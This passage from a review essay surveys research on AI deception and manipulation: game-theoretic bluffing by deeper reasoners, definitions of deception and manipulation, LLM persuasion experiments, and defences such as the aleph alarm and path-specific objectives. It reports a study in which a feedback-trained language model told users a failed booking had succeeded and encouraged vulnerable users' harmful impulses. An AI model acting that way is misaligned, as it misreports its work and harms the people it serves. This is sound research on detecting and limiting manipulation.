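The fourth premise follows from the limit on finite levels of reasoning, because a shallower agent's models don't include the deeper agent's reasoning. The shallower agent can still notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

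### A generous first offer

Alon and colleagues study a repeated ultimatum game in which all four premises hold. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing for that round.

There are three kinds of level-0 sender. One makes random offers, and the other two value only what they keep above a minimum, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. These two start with offers close to zero and raise them after each rejection, until a higher offer would no longer be worth making.

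A level-1 receiver uses the offers to infer which kind of sender it faces. If it thinks the sender will respond to rejections, it rejects low offers to get better ones. It accepts whatever a random sender proposes, because rejecting those offers achieves nothing.

A level-2 sender has one of the same two minimums, but can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a self-interested level-0 sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The level-2 sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so a run of low offers can't rule one out, and the receiver stays convinced and keeps accepting.

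For example, suppose the sender offers 0.5 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the other 11, and the receiver accepts every time. The sender keeps 0.5 + 11 × 0.9 = 10.4 units, which is 73% more than the 6 the receiver would have expected a random sender to keep. In the simulations, senders with a minimum of 0.1 kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected, and senders with a minimum of 0.5 kept on average 70% more.

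Deception may be easier in this game than elsewhere because the receiver considers only three kinds of sender, and one is so erratic that imitating it is a nearly perfect disguise. Alon and colleagues argue that other disguises would also work, as long as the receiver's response to the disguise is better for the sender than its response to the truth.

They set out four conditions for deception:

| Condition | What it requires | In the ultimatum game |
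|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Deceiving pays at least as well as any other plan | Low offers later make up for the generous first one |
| False belief | For some period, the target thinks a false description of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one | The receiver thinks the sender is random |
| Regret | The false belief leads the target to act against its own interests | The receiver accepts offers it should reject |
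| Greater depth | The deceiver reasons more deeply than the target, which therefore doesn't notice | The sender is at level 2 and the receiver at level 1 |

The target can't measure its own regret, because it doesn't know how it would have acted if it had seen through the trick. Alon and colleagues therefore estimate regret as the reward the target received minus the reward it expected. This estimate can mislead, since the target may also receive less reward than it expected by chance when the sender really is random.

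The conditions also seem too broad in one way. Alon and colleagues describe the receiver as deceptive when it rejects a level-0 sender's offers so that later offers will be higher, even though that sender has no model of the receiver. By that standard, a shopper who turns down the first price hoping for a lower one is deceiving the shopkeeper.

### Three definitions

In ordinary use, deception means deliberately causing a false belief in order to gain from it. In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a more precise definition that depends only on how agents behave. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other wrongly believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't.

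In this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would act differently if it had seen that the claim was false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy. The test is whether the agent would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong nine times out of ten, but its enemy can't see whether it is. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating. If the enemy never attacked, a weak army would retreat and get 3, so it defends only to deter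 an attack. The enemy acts as though the army were strong, so the bluff counts as deception.

The enemy, however, knows that weak armies bluff. It still does best to hold back, because 90% of the armies it sees defending are strong. The bluff fails Alon and colleagues' fourth condition because neither side reasons more deeply than the other. That condition seems too strict, since poker players of equal skill often deceive each other.

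Manipulation is a wider idea. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no agreed definition, but identified four questions that most definitions depend on:

- Incentive: did training reward the system for changing people's behaviour or beliefs?
- Intent: does the system act as though it were planning to bring about that change?
- Covertness: is the person unaware of how the system is trying to influence them?
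- Harm: does the influence leave the person worse off?

Some researchers use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't accept it has been coerced. Deception is a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with the truth. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about some recent crashes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that manipulation isn't always covert, since a guilt trip can be manipulative even if the target sees exactly what is happening. More recent work still mostly relies on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them.

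The EU's AI Act puts more weight on harm. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

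The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban requires intent, but the phrase "aim or effect" suggests otherwise. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. This matters because a program's intent is hard to determine. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system can take on its designer's intention, but that this is more complicated when the system acts independently of its designer.

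### A car, a teacher and a bluff

The three definitions often disagree about the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | Deception (Ward) | Manipulation (Carroll) | Banned by Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car edges over, then merges | No | No, because the driver can see what it is doing | No |
| A car edges over as a test, planning to pull back | Yes, if the driver slows because he thinks it is merging | Probably, because he doesn't know the purpose | Only if significant harm is likely |
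| An agent teaches its partner a better strategy | No | Usually not, because the partner benefits | No |
| A weak army bluffs | Yes | Yes | Only if an AI system does it and significant harm to people is likely |

If the car really does merge, Walter's belief is correct, but that doesn't make the car's behaviour fair. He can yield and get 0, or keep his speed and get −10. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable choice, which fits his position quite well. A rule against deception wouldn't protect him from a car that always pushes in.

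An autonomous car that edges over only to test how a human driver reacts can mislead him even if, like Sadigh's planner, it has no model of what he thinks the movement means. How much this matters depends on whether he slows for a moment or swerves and crashes.

Teaching shows why influence alone is a poor test of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. It has an incentive to change what students believe, it does so systematically, and the students may not know why the exercises come in that order. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include ordinary maths tutoring. Ella also changes Walter's expectations on purpose when she leads him to the library. Unlike the sender in the ultimatum game, she leaves him with a true belief and better off.

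These two tests can give different results. An agent could mislead a partner for the partner's own good, or use true statements to lead someone into a bad deal. It can also be hard to say whether someone is better off, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing how people change with the system to how they would have changed without it, but the choice of comparison involves value judgements. For example, it isn't obvious whether the alternative to a news recommender is a random selection of articles, a competitor's recommender or no news at all.

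### Deception without a model of belief

Alon and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is necessary for deception. That conclusion depends heavily on their fourth condition, which makes a difference in depth part of the definition of deception. They also mention a parasite that gets into an ants' nest by looking like an ant. It fools the guards without any theory of mind, though not deliberately.

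The claim fails under Ward's definition, which doesn't require the deceiver to represent anyone's beliefs. Sahbane and colleagues trained a simple program by having it play the war game repeatedly with random policies. Without safeguards, it learned to bluff just because bluffing scored well.

Language models can learn to exploit people in a similar way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, who rated its responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over several rounds, training made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The training method contained no explicit model of what a user believes.

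In one test, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave worse ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for advice about harmful impulses such as taking drugs or stealing. Where users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

The model could also single out vulnerable users. When only 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If we assume that these users like only encouragement and the others like only good advice, the reason is that giving everyone good advice would please 98% of users, while telling the two groups apart could please them all. Harmful responses would then be so rare that an average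 over all users would hide them.

The users in these experiments were all simulated, and the researchers chose what kind of feedback these users gave. The results show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how many real people would respond that way. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people who were checking the models' answers.

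This is an imperfect counterexample to the claim about theory of mind, because a language model may have learned an implicit model of people from its training text. In its written reasoning, the trained model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive the user for that supposed benefit. But written reasoning can differ from whatever produces a model's answer, so it doesn't settle the matter, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

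The evidence suggests that a system can exploit people without theory of mind, but that theory of mind lets it plan the exploitation. A system that learns only from feedback has to find a trick by chance and be rewarded for it. A planner with a good model of someone's beliefs could work out a new trick and use it in their first interaction. The two routes call for different precautions, since a system without explicit belief models could still learn to exploit people from feedback.

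### Persuasion in MindGames

Modelling a listener's mind should also make an agent more persuasive. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, such as how safe language models are and how fast they develop. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

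The target prefers one proposal at first, but would prefer a second if it had all the facts. The persuader wants it to choose the third, and can achieve this by revealing only two of the missing facts. The persuader can't lie, so the game rewards misleading someone with the truth, as in the example of the plane crashes.

In one version, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants, while in the other it has to ask or guess. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and always chose the best proposal given what it knew. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time when it could see the target's information, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. The 124 human persuaders succeeded 22% of the time when they could see it and 29% when they couldn't.

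In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 and then replaced the program with people. The table shows how often the target chose what the persuader wanted.

| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown | Person, target's mind hidden | Person, target's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
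| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 seemed unable to find out what it needed to know. It asked fewer questions per game than the human persuaders (4.7 compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts, often including the wrong ones. Against people with assigned preferences, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and still succeeded about half the time.

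People may have been easier to persuade because they volunteered information about what they wanted, and because some went along with the persuader when they lost nothing by it. They don't seem to have been careless, since in the experiment with assigned preferences their choices were never worse for them than those the program would have made with the same information, and in 19% of games they were better. The persuader's proposal was sometimes better for both sides than the target's original choice, so successful persuasion in this game didn't always harm the target.

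Access to the target's mental states raised o3's success rate by 59 percentage points when the target was a program. When the targets were people, the gain was 15 points in one experiment, which was not statistically significant, and 51 points in another. The 51-point gain comes from only 41 games, and it was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. Human persuaders showed no significant gain in any experiment.

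These results show that a model can persuade people without finding out much about them. They're weaker evidence that o3 lacks theory of mind, because it may have planned its questions badly or expected a more talkative partner. Newer models may also do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that frontier AI was more persuasive than prepared and motivated human experts talking to strangers, but this doesn't show whether the AI's advantage came from modelling the listener.

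### What information about the listener adds

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. Some of the models received information about the person they were trying to persuade. Depending on the method, this included the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes details such as age, gender and party.

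Information about the listener increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point with every method. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the roughly 8-point effect of a basic prompt. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so information about the listener had roughly the same effect as one or two extra claims. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a system can mislead people without tailoring anything to them.

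Smaller experiments have produced mixed results. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved closer to its view were 82% higher than with a human debater. Without that information, the odds were 21% higher, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The 82% increase was significant, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%, so the benefit of the personal information is very uncertain.

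Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations instead of opinions. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participants read appeals from six charities and could donate some or all of a 10-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 or human writers had tailored some of the appeals to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailoring increased donations in the second experiment. In the first, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse, which suggests that a mistaken model of the reader can be worse than none. Both the effects and the donations were small.

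An AI may be able to influence people without tailoring its arguments to them. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people read about a fictional situation in which an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. The results suggest that people tended to side with the assistant even when it used no information about them. The reviews of earlier work in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describe the evidence on personalisation as conflicting.

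These experiments test only the value of extra information given to a model in advance. Even without it, a model can respond to what the listener says during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 changed opinions by about 3 to 3.6 points more than a fixed 200-word message from the same model. Part of that gain may come from adapting to the listener, and part from having more time and space to argue.

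A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of listeners by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure how the effect varies between people, especially among those most likely to be vulnerable.

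## Detecting and limiting manipulation

A target that can't follow its deceiver's reasoning can still check whether its predictions keep failing. In an example from Alon and colleagues, ants should become suspicious of a parasite that looks like an ant but eats without ever working. Designers can also act earlier by building systems that gain less from misleading people.

### Noticing a trick without understanding it

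Alon and colleagues turned this idea into a test called the aleph mechanism and gave it to the level-1 receiver in their repeated ultimatum game. The receiver knows three types of sender, one random and two self-interested. After each round, it takes these steps:

1. It simulates how each type might have played so far, using 200 samples.
2. It checks whether the real offers look typical of each type. It compresses the list of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares the result with the simulated lists. Repetitive lists shrink more than varied ones.
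3. It checks whether its total winnings are in the normal range for each type.
4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
5. If at least one type remains, it plays as before. If none does, it stops relying on its models and rejects every further offer.

The check on winnings can detect manipulation that Bayesian updating misses. In the earlier example, the sender offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 every time. Updating can't rule out a random sender, but such a sender would rarely pay so little in total. After two rounds the receiver has 0.6, and a random sender would pay that little 23% of the time. This falls to 9% after three rounds and 3% after four.

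The generous first offer rules out the self-interested types. If the receiver treats the lowest and highest 10% of totals as abnormal, it also rules out the random type after the third round. The receiver then knows that none of its models explains the sender's behavior, but not what the sender is doing.

### What the alarm gains and costs

In the simulations, the mechanism cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. But the same example shows that a lower ratio doesn't always leave the receiver better off.

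| | Sender's total | Receiver's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 10.4 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Alarm after round 3, sender doesn't adapt | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Sender pays just enough to avoid the alarm | 7.7 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the sender has to give up about 4.2 over the first 11 rounds to stay in the normal range. It can then offer 0.1 in the final round, when the receiver has no later round in which to retaliate. These figures don't account for the compression check, which would also force the sender to vary its offers.

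A deceived receiver wins 0.1 per round. Alon and colleagues found that against a sender with a minimum of 0.1, the best settings doubled that amount, while others cut it by more than half. Against a sender with a minimum of 0.5, the receiver won more than 0.1 per round only with the loosest settings. That sender had little to gain from higher offers, so it soon set off the alarm.

The sender can simulate the test as well as the receiver can, so it learns to pass. Alon and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The sender still pretends to be random, but it has to give up more to do so.

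The mechanism also raises false alarms. With a truly random sender, the receiver's average winnings fell from 0.5 per round to about 0.4 even at the loosest settings. The probability of a false alarm at some point in the game was just under one half at those settings and almost 1 at the strictest. In any one round, a range that leaves out the top and bottom 10% of totals wrongly excludes a random sender about 20% of the time, and one that leaves out the top and bottom 30% does so about 60% of the time. The risk grows over the 12 rounds because the receiver never reconsiders a type it has ruled out.

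False alarms matter most when deceivers are rare. Suppose 10 partners in 100 are deceivers, and the alarm goes off for all of them and for 45% of the honest partners. About 40 honest partners then set it off, so four in five alarms are false. An unexpectedly generous partner can also set it off, because the check on winnings has an upper limit. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a probability, and giving a warning first if the players can communicate.

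### Why the threat has to be believable

Once the alarm has gone off, the receiver forgoes 0.1 each time it rejects a 0.1 offer. In the example, nine rejections leave it with 0.7 instead of 1.6. A receiver free to reconsider would accept the offers, and a sender that could simulate this receiver would know that and ignore the threat.

The threat therefore works only if the receiver can't back out. In the simulations, the rule is part of the receiver's program and the sender knows it. The sender loses 0.9 with each rejection, so a believable threat gives it a strong reason to make better offers. The receiver can't avoid Goodhart's law by keeping the test secret, because a sender that doesn't know about the alarm has no reason to change its behaviour.

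Defence is cheaper when the target has a safe option. Alon and colleagues also tested the mechanism in a 12-round zero-sum game with two possible payoff tables. The row player knows which table is in use, and the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. One table gives the row player these payoffs, and the column player loses whatever the row player gains:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
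|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the other table, Left gives the row player 0 and Middle gives 4. Bottom is the better row there because the payoffs under Right are reversed. A level-2 row player can therefore open with Bottom to suggest that the other table is in use. A level-1 column player then picks Left and loses 4. A level-3 column player expects the bluff, picks Right and wins 2.

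With the aleph mechanism, the row player notices that these replies are unusual and switches to a minimax policy, choosing the action with the best worst case. This is Top, which never loses. The column player's best reply is Middle, and both score 0. In the ultimatum game, however, the receiver can protect itself from low offers only by giving up money.

Alon and colleagues suggest using a similar check on a language model's output to catch people who use the model to manipulate others, but they haven't tested this. It would require a good simulation of honest conversation, which is much harder to build than a simulation of offers between 0 and 1. Deterrence would also require a penalty that the manipulator cares about, such as losing access to the model.

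### Seeing intent in noise

Deeper reasoning helps an agent recognize tricks, but it can also make the agent suspect tricks that aren't there. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* gives the example of a friend who doesn't wave back. He may not have seen you, he may have chosen to ignore you, or he may even have followed you there to upset you by ignoring you. All three explanations fit what you saw, but each assumes more reasoning on his part than the one before.

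The paper tests this in the ultimatum game with a level-3 receiver, which accounts for the possibility that a level-2 sender is pretending to be random. This receiver takes about five rounds to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with two for a level-1 receiver, but the delay does limited damage.

The level-3 receiver does much worse with a simple self-interested sender, because it has no model of one. The level-2 senders it expects usually open with 0.1 to 0.4, so it decides that offers near zero must be random and accepts them. Because it doesn't reject them, it never finds out that the sender would have offered more.

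This receiver loses money by being too passive rather than too suspicious, because it assumes that its partner is either random or exactly one level below it. The paper suggests letting the receiver expect a mixture of levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, though this would take more computation. Noise alone didn't make the receiver suspicious. When the simulated agents all behaved erratically, it interpreted random offers as a harmless sender's mistakes.

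Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Between Prudence and Paranoia*, had already reported that overly sophisticated agents lose trust and reward. Both papers rely on simulations, so they show how excessive suspicion could arise but don't establish that it arises this way in people. *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia* links paranoia to lower trust among real participants in an investment game, but doesn't show that paranoid people reason more deeply. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* comes closer to testing depth of reasoning. Its participants play artificial opponents that imitate people but stay at one level of sophistication, so the researchers can measure how quickly participants adjust their own level.

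Software has to make the same adjustment. Wagner, Alon and colleagues argue in *Mind Your Theory* that much of the work on language models neglects the decision of whether to model another mind, and how deeply. One open problem Alon lists is how to match the depth of reasoning to the partner and the situation.

### Giving no credit for changing a person

A designer can also try to remove the system's reason to manipulate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Rewarding a system for producing the "right" beliefs would be dangerous, so they calculate rewards as though the system couldn't affect beliefs at all:

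score of an action = expected reward if the system takes the action, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

They call this a path-specific objective because it leaves out any effect that reaches the reward by way of the delicate part.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent's reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path and has no reason to help them.

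Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who grow fonder of whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but didn't stop it. Even a system that picked articles at random changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the system's unintended effects are harmless.

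The calculation also requires an estimate of what the person would have believed otherwise. Experiments can't provide this estimate beyond a single step, so the designer needs a simulation or additional assumptions.

### Penalising changed preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) penalises changes in preferences whether or not the system had an incentive to cause them. The recommender earns points for how well the items it recommends suit three sets of preferences: users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommendations stand in for natural change.

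| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement (top row) by about 30%. The higher total is unsurprising, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. More encouragingly, the method still worked when the recommender was trained on a model of users learned from their past choices, raising the total from 3.36 to 15.52.

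All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation to reward changing their preferences. The penalty also discourages harmless changes, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because it can't distinguish an addiction to outrage from a new interest in opera.

### What each limit would forbid

These limits have drawbacks, as the example in which Ella leads Walter from the café to the library shows. Each meeting is worth 1 point at the café and 2 at the library. The table shows how Ella would score the two plans over ten days under each limit.

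| Limit | Stay at the café | Switch to the library | Ella's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | Library |
| Path-specific objective | 10 | 0 | Café |
| Penalty for changing Walter | 30 | 18 | Café |
| Bonus for legible behaviour | 20 | 27 | Library |

The path-specific objective treats Walter's expectation as delicate. It scores Ella's switch to the library as though he kept going to the café, so the switch earns nothing. But if the café closed for a day and Ella had to use the library, he would expect her there the next day, and she could then keep going to the library.

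The penalty adds to Ella's real score the points she would have scored if Walter had kept his initial expectation and the points she would have scored if that expectation had developed naturally. Walter would have expected the café in both cases, so staying earns 10 points on all three scores. Ella would switch only if the combined weight of the two added scores were less than 0.8 times the weight of her real score.

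The legibility bonus gives Ella 1 point whenever Walter correctly predicts where she is going. She loses it only on the first day of the switch. But a rule against ever misleading him would forbid the switch, because any change of habit surprises people at first.

None of these calculations include Walter's own payoffs, so every number in the table would stay the same even if he hated going to the library. The first two limits block both helpful and harmful influence, while the bonus permits both as long as he can see where Ella is going.

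Asking Walter afterwards would help distinguish them. *RLHS* (2025) proposes this for chatbots that give advice. Evaluators, who can be people or another language model, rate the advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. This should reduce the chatbot's incentive to make users too optimistic about the outcome. In Williams and colleagues' booking test, for example, users who learned they had no ticket would probably have rated the false confirmation badly.

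The result depends on how far ahead the simulation runs. Walter would object to the library after one day, be indifferent after two and approve after three. The method also relies on his later judgement, so it wouldn't protect him from a system that changed what he wanted and then asked whether he was satisfied.

### Testing the limits on people

Alon et al., Farquhar et al. and Carroll et al. tested these methods only on simulated agents and users. Dragan et al. and Yu et al. tested legible behaviour with people, but they measured how well people inferred goals and coordinated, not whether legibility protected them from manipulation.

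*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* provides measures that researchers could use for such a test. Its experiments with people in the US, the UK and India cover public policy, finance and health, and some decisions have real stakes. The experiments separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Both measures are useful because a model could stop using recognisable techniques and still mislead people.

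A fair test of a limit meant to reduce manipulation would give people the same model with and without the limit. It would include tasks in which good advice should change their minds, because otherwise a model that never influenced anyone would get a perfect score. A test of an alarm meant to detect manipulation would need many honest partners, including erratic and unusually generous ones, to show how often false alarms would lead people to refuse a good offer.
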